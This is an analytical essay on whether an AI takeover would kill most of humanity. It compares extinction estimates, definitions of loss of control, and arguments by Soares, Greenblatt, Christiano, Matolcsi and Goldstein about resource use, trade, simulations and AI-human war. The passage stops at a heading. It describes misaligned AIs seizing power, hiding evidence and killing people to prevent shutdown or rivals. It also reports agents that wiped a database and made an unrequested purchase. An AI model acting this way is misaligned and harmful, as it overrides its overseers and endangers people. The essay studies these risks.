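# Whether AI takeover would kill most people, and whether warnings should stress extinction or loss of human control

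## What AI takeover, extinction and loss of human control mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems that do not share human aims gain effectively all power without human consent. Researchers disagree about what would happen to people afterwards. Some expect everyone to die, while others expect only some people to die, or expect humanity to live on with no say in its future. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone warning the public has to decide whether to talk mainly about death or about the loss of human control.

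Two statements made within a day of each other in September 2026 show the difference between extinction and loss of control. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects "we will permanently lose control of it", and that if this happens "most people could die".

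Hubinger and Christiano make different claims. Hubinger puts a 10% chance on everyone dying. Christiano expects a loss of control, which could then lead to the deaths of most people, rather than all. His numbers (4% over the next year, 15% over the next three) are for "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and he gives none for deaths. Getting from his 15% to a 10% chance of extinction over the same three years requires assuming that two in three such losses of control would kill everyone, which he may or may not believe.

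The two men do worry about the same kind of system, superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. In the rest of his post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said he fears superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Misaligned AI pursues aims that seriously conflict with what its developers intended. Christiano's account of how misalignment could arise starts with reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns an agent a high score. An agent trained this way could end up with goals that were only correlated with the score during training, then seek power and hide the evidence in pursuit of them. It could do this without hating anyone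 or being conscious.

### Takeover, loss of control and disempowerment

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, gives one of the more careful definitions of takeover in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He defines it as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisation, with no human group controlling them. This excludes cases where a general uses obedient AI systems to become dictator of the world, where AIs gain their power by trading with humans and mostly keep their agreements, or where digital post-humans, such as emulated human minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

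Loss of control is a looser term. It means that humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems, and when people discuss takeover they have the permanent form in mind. Official definitions don't agree on that last part. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a playbook on the subject for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compare the two with the broadest backing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Take a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, which really happened. Read literally, the European wording covers that case, and the other wording clearly doesn't, since people regained control with no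 trouble. (Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the European code meant to include it.)

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that most writers use "loss of control" to mean losing control of the AI itself, but people ultimately care about things like a reliable food supply. Writers often imply that losing control of the AI leads to losing control of these things, without explaining how. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control comes in levels, and one group can have it while another has lost it. People could also lose control through AI-caused disruption alone, without any AI gaining anything, and at capabilities far below superintelligence. This definition makes the term more precise, but also extends it to many situations that nobody would call a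 takeover.

People can also lose control without AI seizing power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts a distinction from the International AI Safety Report. In active loss of control, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or because they trust the systems, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The passive form does not fit neatly within the definition of takeover, since people may agree to each step without having agreed to the outcome.

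Disempowerment is the broadest of these outcomes. Humans permanently lose the ability to decide their own collective future, whether or not they stay alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a disempowered humanity could be numerous and materially prosperous. They count people as disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. Delegating a lot of work to machines doesn't count as long as people can still revise the arrangement. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, separates three forms of disempowerment. AIs might actively exercise power over humans (domination), undermine people's power to get what they want (incapacitation), or simply play the key role in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement).

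### Apollo Research's degrees of loss of control

The Apollo playbook sorts loss of control by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, which they used to measure both severity and persistence. From these 12 scenarios, they derived three degrees of loss of control.

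- **Deviation**: some harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily. An example is the OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, adapted from a threshold the US government uses for national-level events. None of the 12 scenarios falls here, and the authors conclude that such events are not really loss of control.
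- **Bounded loss of control**: great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and humans eventually pull the systems offline.
- **Strict loss of control**: maximally severe and permanent harm. The remaining four scenarios belong here, and all four are human extinction.

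The playbook's method seems useful for policymakers who want to tell a brief disruption from a catastrophe. It doesn't address what follows a takeover, because the playbook excludes human disempowerment as too uncertain for the method. Measuring harm in dollars also makes this gap hard to fill. If AIs ran a booming economy and humans had no say, there might be hardly any economic damage, yet the loss would be permanent. A method that uses one dollar figure for both severity and persistence can't show that difference. The playbook also describes its upper boundary as the point where humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense", which on a plain reading would include people who are alive but powerless.

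### Counting the dead

Extinction means that every human is dead. A catastrophe that killed billions but left some survivors would not be extinction, even if they were unable to have children, until the last of them died. Omnicide is the killing of all or almost all humans, intended or not. Mass death is the death of a large share of people, short of extinction. Because "large" is vague, each estimate needs its own threshold.

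Greenblatt's definition of death differs from the medical one. He counts a person as dead if an AI changes them, without their informed consent, into someone extremely different or in a way they would consider as bad as death. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it, he would count everyone as dead. He also counts a person as dead if their brain is digitally copied and they would object to this on reflection, but as alive if they would be fine with it. He defines extinction as everyone being dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

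Expected fatalities are the average share of people who die, weighted over all outcomes by their probability:

expected fatalities = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

where each *p* is the probability of an outcome and each *f* is the share of people who die in it. Suppose there is a 25% chance that everyone dies and a 75% chance that nobody does. Expected fatalities are 25%. They are also 25% if exactly a quarter of humanity is certain to die. Only the first case carries any risk of extinction, so one number can't stand in for the other (Greenblatt's own guess for expected fatalities is about twice his guess for extinction).

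### Three quantities behind one percentage

A statement like "there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" combines three separate beliefs. One is the chance that a takeover happens. Another is the chance that everyone dies if it does. The last is the chance that AI leads to everyone's death by some other route, without any takeover. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* names the main alternative, which is humans turning very powerful AI into a weapon, for instance to make biological or chemical weapons. A failed takeover attempt that killed people would also belong here if no successful one ever followed. Put together:

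P(extinction from AI) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover) + P(extinction from AI without takeover)

Here are three invented forecasters, all talking about the same period.

| | Takeover | Extinction, given takeover | Extinction by other AI routes | Total extinction risk | Takeover with survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 20% | 2% | 10% | 32% |
| Ben | 10% | 20% | 1% | 3% | 8% |
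| Carla | 10% | 95% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.5% |

Ana and Carla both put the risk of extinction at 10%. But Ana puts the risk of takeover at 40%, compared with Carla's 10%, and expects some people to survive it. Ben also puts the risk of takeover at 10%, but he and Carla disagree about nearly everything that would happen afterward. A headline that compared Ana's 10% for extinction with Ben's 10% for takeover would make them seem to agree, even though Ana's estimates of both risks are higher than Ben's.

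The same problem affects p(doom), the popular shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI ends in catastrophe. As Axios notes, some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Ana's p(doom) is 10% if she means extinction and 42% if she counts every takeover. Carla's only rises from 10% to 10.5%. Estimates can also cover different periods. Hubinger's figure is for a decade and Christiano's is for three years, so they wouldn't be directly comparable even if they measured the same outcome.

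### Four outcomes after a takeover

The table below lists what could happen to people after a takeover and which common phrases cover each outcome.

| Outcome | "Extinction", "kill all humans" | "Omnicide" | "Most people die" | "Takeover", "disempowerment" | "Doom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most dead, survivors powerless | No | Only if almost all die | Yes | Yes | Depends on the speaker |
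| Most alive but powerless | No | No | No | Yes | Depends on the speaker |
| Alive and well kept, but powerless | No | No | No | Yes | Depends on the speaker |

"Permanent loss of control", like "takeover", covers all four rows, while Apollo's strict loss of control covers only the top one. For some phrases, it is unclear which rows they cover. For example, Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher whom VandeHei and Allen quote, warned of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and readers have to decide which rows count as similarly bad.

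The third row includes a takeover that kills three billion people, because most of humanity would still be alive, even though that would be by far the largest mass death in history. It also includes survivors living in shelters on a ruined planet. The rows are not strictly ordered from worst to best. Greenblatt notes that living people could end up in conditions as bad as death or worse, so the top row might be better for some of them.

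### Who needs the number

Greenblatt thinks that, on typical worldviews, people should probably act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, and whether they put the chance of extinction after a takeover at 10% or 90%. In any of these cases, he argues, a takeover would disempower humans and would probably make the long-run future much worse.

Greenblatt's point seems right for people who care mostly about the long-run future, because for them most of the loss comes from the takeover itself, however many people it kills. It's less obvious for people who care mostly about those alive today. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance of takeover and expects a takeover to kill 25% of people, their own risk of dying this way is about 2.5%. If they expect it to kill 90%, their risk is about 9%. Either risk is far more than most people would accept from a new technology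 that offered them nothing, so Greenblatt's point still holds on the question of whether to prevent a takeover. It is weaker when people also weigh the benefits of AI. A person who hopes that advanced AI will cure the disease they are dying of might reasonably accept a 2.5% risk and refuse a 9% one.

The number also matters to people who write public warnings, because the prediction that "everyone will die" may be false even if a takeover happens. It matters too to anyone deciding whether to prepare for a takeover that prevention fails to stop. Greenblatt mentions that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts even if AIs still take over in the long run. The value of those measures depends on how many people would survive the takeover itself.

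## Theoretical arguments on whether AIs in full control would leave people alive

If AIs had taken over and no army or government could threaten them any longer, people's survival would depend on the AIs' goals and on how much they would have to give up to leave people alone. Nobody has observed anything like this, so the debate relies on analogies and rough arithmetic. Much of it has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers post essays and debate them in the comments.

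### The resource argument

The best-known argument that AI would kill people comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that an AI needn't hate people to kill them, because "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two similar statements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that people consist of useful resources and depend on many more. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, thought an AI would probably not care about people either way but might still wipe them out while pursuing another goal, since most goals could use resources that humans are using now.

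Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, spelled the argument out. Soares, also of MIRI, asked what an AI would do if it were truly indifferent to people. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The AI places no value on whether people live or die.
2. It can achieve its goals better with more matter and energy.
3. People's bodies, the living things around them and the sunlight they depend on are all matter and energy that it could use.
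4. Taking these things gains the AI more than it spends.
5. So it takes them, and people die.

Many people object that an AI could ignore the Earth because the universe is full of better resources, such as asteroids. Soares answers that the Sun holds a great deal of energy, and that an AI that surrounded it with collectors (a Dyson sphere) would leave the Earth to freeze, even if it never acted against people directly. An indifferent AI would use both the Sun and the Earth's living things, as long as each yielded more energy than it took to collect.

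An AI would gain some energy by burning the living world, but not much. Soares estimated that burning the life on a square metre would release about ten times the energy that area gets from a day's sunlight, though he warned that he was working from memory and hadn't checked. If he is right, burning everything alive would provide a one-time gain of about ten days' sunlight. That energy would be worth most at the very start, when the AI has few machines. Soares thinks even a small early boost could matter, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so probes that leave sooner can reach more of them.

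Another common answer is that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies that cows survive partly because nobody can yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful than a cow. He thinks their numbers might collapse if lab-grown meat succeeds. Horse numbers fell after the car arrived, and the remaining horses survive because some people like them. On this account, an AI might trade with people until it could turn them into something better to trade with, and after that their survival would depend on the AI being fond of them.

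Soares later added a note at the top of the post clarifying that he was only explaining why an *indifferent* AI would kill people. He agrees that to conclude everyone would die, one must also show that a misaligned AI probably wouldn't care about people at all. He and Yudkowsky do believe that everyone would die, and they made that claim the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

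The philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) comes to a similar view in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Most of his paper argues that misaligned AI will disempower humanity by 2100, but near the end he adds that extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment. He reasons that AI could use the space and other resources that people need, and that killing everyone would be a simple way to stop them from interfering. He also finds it hard to think of a plausible reason for an advanced AI to keep people alive if it didn't need their labour.

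Dung's last point is the weakest, because people proposed such reasons before him and have proposed several since. His own comparisons don't support it either. To explain disempowerment, he points to chimpanzees and gorillas, which humans have pushed aside and put in zoos but have not exterminated. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that an argument for extinction has to show why preservation, human intervention, adaptation and biological survival would all fail, which Dung's few sentences on the subject don't do.

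### The rival-AI argument

Soares has a separate argument that doesn't depend on the AI wanting to use the atoms in people's bodies. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and the new one might be a real threat to the first. The first AI could guard against this by watching everyone permanently, but clever people would keep trying to get around the surveillance. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone.

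Paul Christiano replied under Soares's post that the risk of trouble from humans might give a fairly weak AI a reason to kill people, but hardly matters for a very powerful one. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter noted that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with what those people's bodies use anyway.

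This reply seems right for AIs in full control. Building a superintelligence takes a lot of computing hardware, and an AI that ran the world's industry could keep that hardware for itself. If it couldn't stop people from building a rival, it wouldn't yet hold effectively all the power. The rival-AI argument matters more while power is still contested.

### What sparing people would cost

Christiano's first complaint about Soares's post was that it gave no numbers for how much more an AI could gain by killing people. His own guess was between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of the AI's resources.

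In 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure. He agrees with Soares that AIs with full power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of industrial expansion. Their industry might boil the oceans, take apart the living world for material or dismantle the planet. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

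If sparing people delayed an AI that aims to settle the reachable universe, it would lose far more from the delay than from giving up a planet or even a star, which is almost nothing on that scale. Every later step would also be late, and galaxies keep slipping out of reach. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, which is about one part in 5 billion of the total. If alien civilisations are also expanding, the AI loses more, since they take what it doesn't reach in time. Matolcsi puts that loss at no more than one part in 100 million for each year.

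Here are the same figures in stars, at 100 billion stars to a galaxy.

| What the AI gives up | Stars lost | Share of everything it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun, forever | 1 | about 1 in 1.5 billion trillion |
| One month | about 25 billion | about 1 in 60 billion |
| One year | about 300 billion | about 1 in 5 billion |
| One year, with aliens expanding too | up to about 15 trillion | at most 1 in 100 million |

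The AI would lose as much from a month's delay as from giving up 25 billion stars, but that is only one part in 60 billion of the total, which is within Christiano's range. The length of the delay depends on how fast the AI's industry grows. Christiano says it would be hours or days on MIRI's view that progress will be very sudden, a view he finds implausible. So Soares ought to think the AI would lose even less by sparing people than Christiano thinks.

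Greenblatt also compares ways of keeping people alive. Leaving the Earth habitable would take the most resources, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have. Moving people into shelters would take less. An AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then continue wrecking the planet. Scanning people's brains and keeping only digital copies of their minds would take the least, perhaps a trillionth or even less. An AI with a very slight wish to preserve humans might therefore choose shelters or scans. Greenblatt counts unwanted scans as deaths, so scanning might save far fewer people than it seems to.

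### A tiny share of a huge total

By waiting a month, an AI would lose only about one part in 60 billion of the stars it could use, but that is still 25 billion stars, or about three for every person alive. An AI that simply added up the value of each outcome would wait only if it valued each human life more than what it could make from three stars.

A sceptical commenter on Greenblatt's notes used made-up numbers to describe an AI that cares about people a little. The AI loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use as it likes, so killing 8 billion people would be as bad for it as losing 8 million stars. The commenter thought this was enough for the AI to slow its expansion and let people live. But at Ord's rate, 8 million stars become unreachable in about 14 minutes, so an AI with these values would not wait a month to spare people.

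When another reader raised this kind of objection, Greenblatt explained that by a small motivation he means a readiness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of everything, however much that turns out to be. He added that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. That seems true, because most people treat mass murder as something they just don't do and wouldn't work out how many stars it was worth. An AI that cared a little about humans might have motives like that, and would then reliably spare them. But it might instead trade lives against stars at a fixed rate, like the AI in the example, in which case it would not reliably spare them.

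### Care left over from training

Christiano thinks there are many ways for an AI to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it. Preferences form messily, which is part of why alignment is hard, and he suspects that most minds don't have simple, coherent ones. He notes in his comment on Soares's post that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are pretty sure don't exist. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care even this much.

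Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He refers readers to two older ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. The fragility of value is the idea that an AI that got human values right except for one part could still produce a world with hardly anything people care about.

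Soares's better objection is that an AI could care about something like humans without wanting to keep the existing ones. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a bit about something somewhat like humans. But people who love nature might, if they had the power, remake the wilderness so that wild animals no longer suffered, and an AI might likewise build an improved version of humans and have no use for the originals. The sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines crude simulated humans who praise the AI's work around the clock. In a 2025 reply to Greenblatt, Soares again argued that any weak preferences about humans would probably come out distorted, and that the people who now exist would probably not be the best way to satisfy them.

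Greenblatt thinks an AI might care about people in a different way, by respecting what existing people want, just as many humans would leave aliens alone on their planet even if humans could put it to better use. Such an AI wouldn't replace people with improved ones, because the existing people would object. Critics answer that this is a very specific thing for an AI to care about, and that humans are the only minds known to care about it.

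The critics are right that one species is weak evidence, and humans' record with weaker peoples is not reassuring. However, developers train AI systems on human writing and try to make them behave well, so an AI's goals are not picked at random, and a system that goes wrong might keep some of what its developers were aiming for. It seems hard to be confident about whether this would include respect for living people.

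An AI's small preferences can also lead it to kill people. Christiano says that if sparing everyone takes so few resources, a slight preference for people's deaths matters as much as a slight preference for their survival. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might come to want something done to humans that amounts to killing them, because humans are so prominent in training. He thinks this is unlikely, since an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people alive at the time.

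### Payment from aliens and from other worlds

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if someone would give it something in return. Greenblatt's examples of who might do this include aliens that the AI meets later as it spreads through space, since some of them might care what had happened to the species that built it.

Soares agrees that an AI might save scans of human brains and sell them to aliens. But stored scans need no food, air or shelter, so an AI that only wanted the payment might well kill people and keep the scans. Soares expects most versions of this to involve a step that most people would call death. The sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes also doubts that there are many buyers, because general kindness wouldn't be enough. The aliens would have to be sad about the loss of humans in particular, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't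 make up for. Greenblatt thinks that even if only a tiny fraction of aliens were buyers, that could be enough if they spent a fair share of what they had.

A stranger proposal is acausal trade with buyers the AI never meets. In such a trade, each party does what the other wants because it can predict how the other thinks, even though the two cannot communicate or affect each other. Suppose two people sit in sealed rooms, and each can give up $10 to send $1,000 to the other's family. They will never speak or find out what the other did, but each knows the other's mind well enough to predict the choice. Someone who keeps the $10 should expect that the other person foresaw this and did the same. So both may decide to pay, expecting that a person who reasons the same way will also pay. The trade is called acausal because neither payment causes the other.

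In this case, the trading partners might be versions of humanity that solved alignment. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, such versions exist in parallel branches of reality. They would want the AI in our branch to spare its humans, and the AI would want, say, paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal. So the successful humans would make some paperclips in their own branch, because they predict that an AI that foresees this offer will let its people live.

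Soares, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, argues against an optimistic version of this idea. Under logical decision theory, an agent chooses as though its decision also settled the choices of everyone who reasons the same way, and the predictions others make about it. Soares writes that some people who know of this theory wrongly assume that agents who follow it would be friendly to each other. He thinks they would cooperate when it benefited them. Someone would still have to give the AI something it wanted in exchange for sparing humans, and he doubts that anyone would choose to use their resources on humans in particular.

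Whether the payment would be large enough is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *q* be the share of worlds like ours in which humanity ends up with aligned superintelligence. Let *s* be the share of their resources that these winners spend on paying AIs elsewhere, and *c* the share that an AI gives up by sparing people. For an AI that values every extra star equally, the trade is worth making if

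q × s > (1 − q) × c

Matolcsi thinks winners would readily spend around one part in ten million of their resources. If sparing people delays the AI by a month, the trade works as long as there is at least one winning world for every 6,000 losing ones. If it delays the AI by a year, and the AI loses one part in 100 million as a result, which is his upper limit, the trade requires at least one winning world for every ten losing ones.

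Soares doubts that winners are nearly that common. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, he guesses that the outcome is already "grossly overdetermined", so a person who sees a 20% chance of success shouldn't conclude that 20% of the branches succeed. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips, there are about 38 billion trillion losing worlds for each winner. That is some 25 times the number of stars a winner could reach, so even a winner that gave away everything couldn't give each losing world one star. Matolcsi replies that the AI shouldn't count only the worlds that look like ours today. Civilisations that resembled ours 200 years ago may have done much better since, and some of their people would still want to rescue the others.

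Soares also thinks the winners would struggle to work out each AI's goals, since some AIs would aim to make paperclips and others giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi proposes that the winners simulate how misaligned AIs arise and use resources to further each goal about as often as it appears. Soares suspects that the winners would rather use the resources on their own world. Matolcsi replies that he would contribute, and that a small number of people who felt the same could provide enough.

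Greenblatt mentions that someone might also pay an AI to carry out a threat against humans, which would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

### The AI's suspicion that it is in a simulation

Matolcsi thinks that the same bargain is easier to follow as a story about simulations. He traces the idea to a message-board post by Rolf Nelson in 2007, and Bostrom later discussed it briefly as "anthropic capture". Matolcsi's version works like this:

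1. A future civilisation that has solved alignment runs a large number of simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. They are realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over.
2. If a simulated AI takes over, leaves the people unharmed and rewrites its own code so that they can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, the civilisation gives it ten real planets.
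3. The AI has to do this before it becomes smart enough to find out whether its world is real.
4. If it harms people, or starts testing its world first, the best it can expect is a computer to run on.

An AI that took over the real Earth wouldn't know whether it was in one of these simulations. Leaving the Earth alone would mean giving up one planet if its world was real and gaining ten if it was simulated (the civilisation would give more to an AI that minded the delay). By the time the AI worked out that its world was real, it would already have bound itself to leave the Earth alone.

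Soares argued that humans can't fool a superintelligence with simulations, and that the AI has no particular reason to think a simulator would reward it for being nice to people. Matolcsi accepts this for simulations built with today's technology, but not for ones that far more advanced descendants could run. He thinks those descendants are among the most obvious candidates to simulate this moment in history.

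Commenters on Matolcsi's post raised objections that are harder to answer. One is that nobody alive today can bind the people who would have to pay. A commenter compared this to a child promising to spend all their adult money on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that he is asking for about one part in a hundred million of the money, and that an adult would usually honour a promise that small. The commenter replied that even this share would matter a lot to future people who had a good use for every star.

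The other problem is that a victorious AI could also run simulations. It could fill them with young AIs that pursue their goals without punishment, so that a young AI would see little reason to hold back. If humans had only a small chance of winning, the victorious AIs would have far more resources for simulations than the victorious humans.

Matolcsi admits that the AI, like many people who are shrewd about power, might not take simulation arguments seriously. For the argument to work, the AI would have to be clever enough to take over the world and follow this reasoning, but not clever enough to tell a simulated world from the real one. It would also have to know how to rewrite itself so that the promise lasted, which Matolcsi says amounts to solving the alignment problem for itself. Such an AI could exist, but it seems unwise to count on one.

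### When a small motivation is not enough

Suppose the AI does care slightly, or does expect to be rewarded. Greenblatt describes several ways in which people could die anyway.

A small motivation to spare people might not be enough if the AI is impatient. Greenblatt reckons it could fail if a month's delay would lose the AI much more than one part in a million of what it values. An AI that valued each year just 0.0012% less than the one before would lose about that much from a month's delay. At 1% a year, it would lose about one part in 1,200, roughly 50 million times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. So an AI would lose almost nothing by sparing people only if it were almost perfectly patient. Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs are also less likely to take over. They care less about what they would win, especially if much of its value to them would be gone by the time the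 takeover was complete, and they have more reason to accept a deal from humans.

Several AIs might also be racing each other for resources. Expanding a few days sooner barely changes the total they can get, but it can change which AI gets it. If an AI's industry doubles every month, an AI that pauses for a month to build shelters for people ends up half the size of a rival that didn't. It might prefer that everyone lived but still be unwilling to risk pausing, unless the AIs could agree to pause together. In his comment on Soares's post, Christiano called conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly and doesn't foresee long fights over resources.

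A race among AIs could kill people even if most of them didn't want to expand. Greenblatt notes that just some of them could start a fast industrial expansion, unless the others fought them or reached an agreement with them.

Finally, an AI that cared slightly about keeping people alive might still neglect to do it. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their main work, because each one takes attention and effort. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might handle such priorities better, and he considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely. A stronger motivation, on which the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources, would probably overcome most of these obstacles, and he doesn't rule out an AI having one.

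### Where the disagreement lies

Soares and Greenblatt agree that AIs with complete control and no reason to keep people alive would kill them. Soares also didn't dispute Christiano's estimates of the resources an AI would give up by sparing them when the two argued about the post. The disagreement is about whether an AI misaligned enough to take over would still have some reason to spare living people. Soares, Yudkowsky and Dung need it to be true that such an AI would never, or almost never, have one, and Dung's failure to think of a reason is weak support for that. Near-certainty that everyone dies would require good evidence about how AI motives form, and none of the three has it for systems this powerful.

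The case for survival is also uncertain. The argument from trade depends on guesses about aliens, parallel worlds and the generosity of distant descendants. Leftover care seems a more solid reason for hope because it depends only on the AI itself, but the AI would have to care about the people who already exist, and still do so when the alternative is billions of stars.

Some of the dispute is about what counts as death. Soares allows that aliens might restore people from scans, but he compares this to an afterlife. People who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers, he says, so he sees no need to mention possible restoration each time he says that people will die. Greenblatt also counts many cases of scanning as death. They disagree in substance about whether ordinary people would go on living, on Earth or in shelters. Soares gives a low probability to humanity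 surviving in a confined, low-tech state.

There is good reason to distrust confident answers to this question, because neither side has put much work into it. Christiano wrote that he hadn't thought about it that much, because he considers the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10% or 90%. Soares confirmed that he doesn't think about it much either, since he cares mostly about what happens to the rest of the universe.

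Soares's and Christiano's expectations about how a takeover would go also matter more than either makes clear. Soares expects one AI to win quickly, in which case it would give up the least by sparing people, so his argument that people would die depends almost entirely on the AI not caring about them. Christiano worries more about conflict among several AIs, which could kill people even if every AI preferred to keep them alive.

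## Theoretical arguments on deaths while power is being seized

The arguments about shelters, galaxies and small motivations apply once AIs have taken control. Before that, AIs have to defeat or outmanoeuvre the people who could stop them, and killing those people might help. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says it is unclear how many people would die this way, and that it could be most of humanity or almost nobody.

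A small motivation to spare people protects them much less at this stage. An AI that has already won can keep everyone alive for perhaps a billionth of its resources, but an AI that is still fighting might lose everything by sparing them. Suppose it would win with probability *w* if it killed most people and with probability *v* if it didn't, and that it would give up a share *m* of everything it hopes to win to keep people alive. If losing is worth nothing to it, it spares people only when

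m > w − v

If killing people raises an AI's chance of winning from 98% to 99%, *m* has to be more than one part in 100 for the AI to spare them. An AI that would give up only a billionth falls short by a factor of ten million. Greenblatt thinks a strong motivation could save many people during a takeover, for example if keeping humans alive were one of the AI's top priorities.

### Why an AI might kill to win

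People can resist an AI by cutting the power to data centres, bombing them or building a competing AI, so an AI might kill people to prevent this. It might also kill them after a narrow victory. The reply to Soares in the last section was that a very powerful AI could guard against humans with almost no effort, but an AI that had only just won might not have the machines to do that. Greenblatt notes that killing most people could make such an AI slightly or much more likely to stay in power.

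An AI with rivals has more reason to use violence because waiting is dangerous. Suppose an AI has a peaceful plan that takes two years and works 90% of the time, and a violent plan that works 60% of the time but can start today. With no rivals, the peaceful plan is better. If there is a 50% chance that another AI takes over within those two years, the peaceful plan works only 45% of the time, and the AI would choose it only if it valued human lives at more than 15% of everything it hoped to win. A developer who planned to replace the AI with a newer model would put it under the same pressure.

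Many people could also die in a war that both sides would rather have avoided. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AIs whose goals conflict with humanity's and whose power roughly matches it. He uses a standard model of why countries fight, in which two sides want the same resources and the winner of a war gets whatever the war doesn't destroy. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the resources, each would get 40% on average by fighting (0.5 × 0.8). Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40%, so rational enemies should make a deal.

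AIs and humans might fail to make a deal because they disagree about who would win. If each side thought it had a 70% chance of winning, each would demand at least 56% of what was at stake, and no split could satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely, since nobody can work out an AI's chance of winning a war from its test scores, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from.

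People and AIs might also be unable to trust a deal with each other. If the AIs are getting stronger, they could demand better terms later, which gives people a reason to attack now. The AIs can foresee this and attack first. Some deals, such as one that let humans keep an off switch, would make the problem worse by changing who could win.

Goldstein's argument about limits on war bears most directly on the number of deaths. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each side has cities to lose. AIs may have no civilians or cities, and biological weapons may not affect them. Their data centres may also be inside human cities, so people might be unable to attack them without killing other people. He thinks a war could easily become total because there would be no obvious limits for both sides to respect.

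This seems too pessimistic in one respect, because AIs would have data centres and power stations to lose, and people could threaten to destroy these unless the AIs spared their cities. Goldstein himself suggests something similar, adapting the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a published list to show which computing cluster people would destroy in return for each city. This might work if people could find and destroy the clusters.

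### Why it might kill few people

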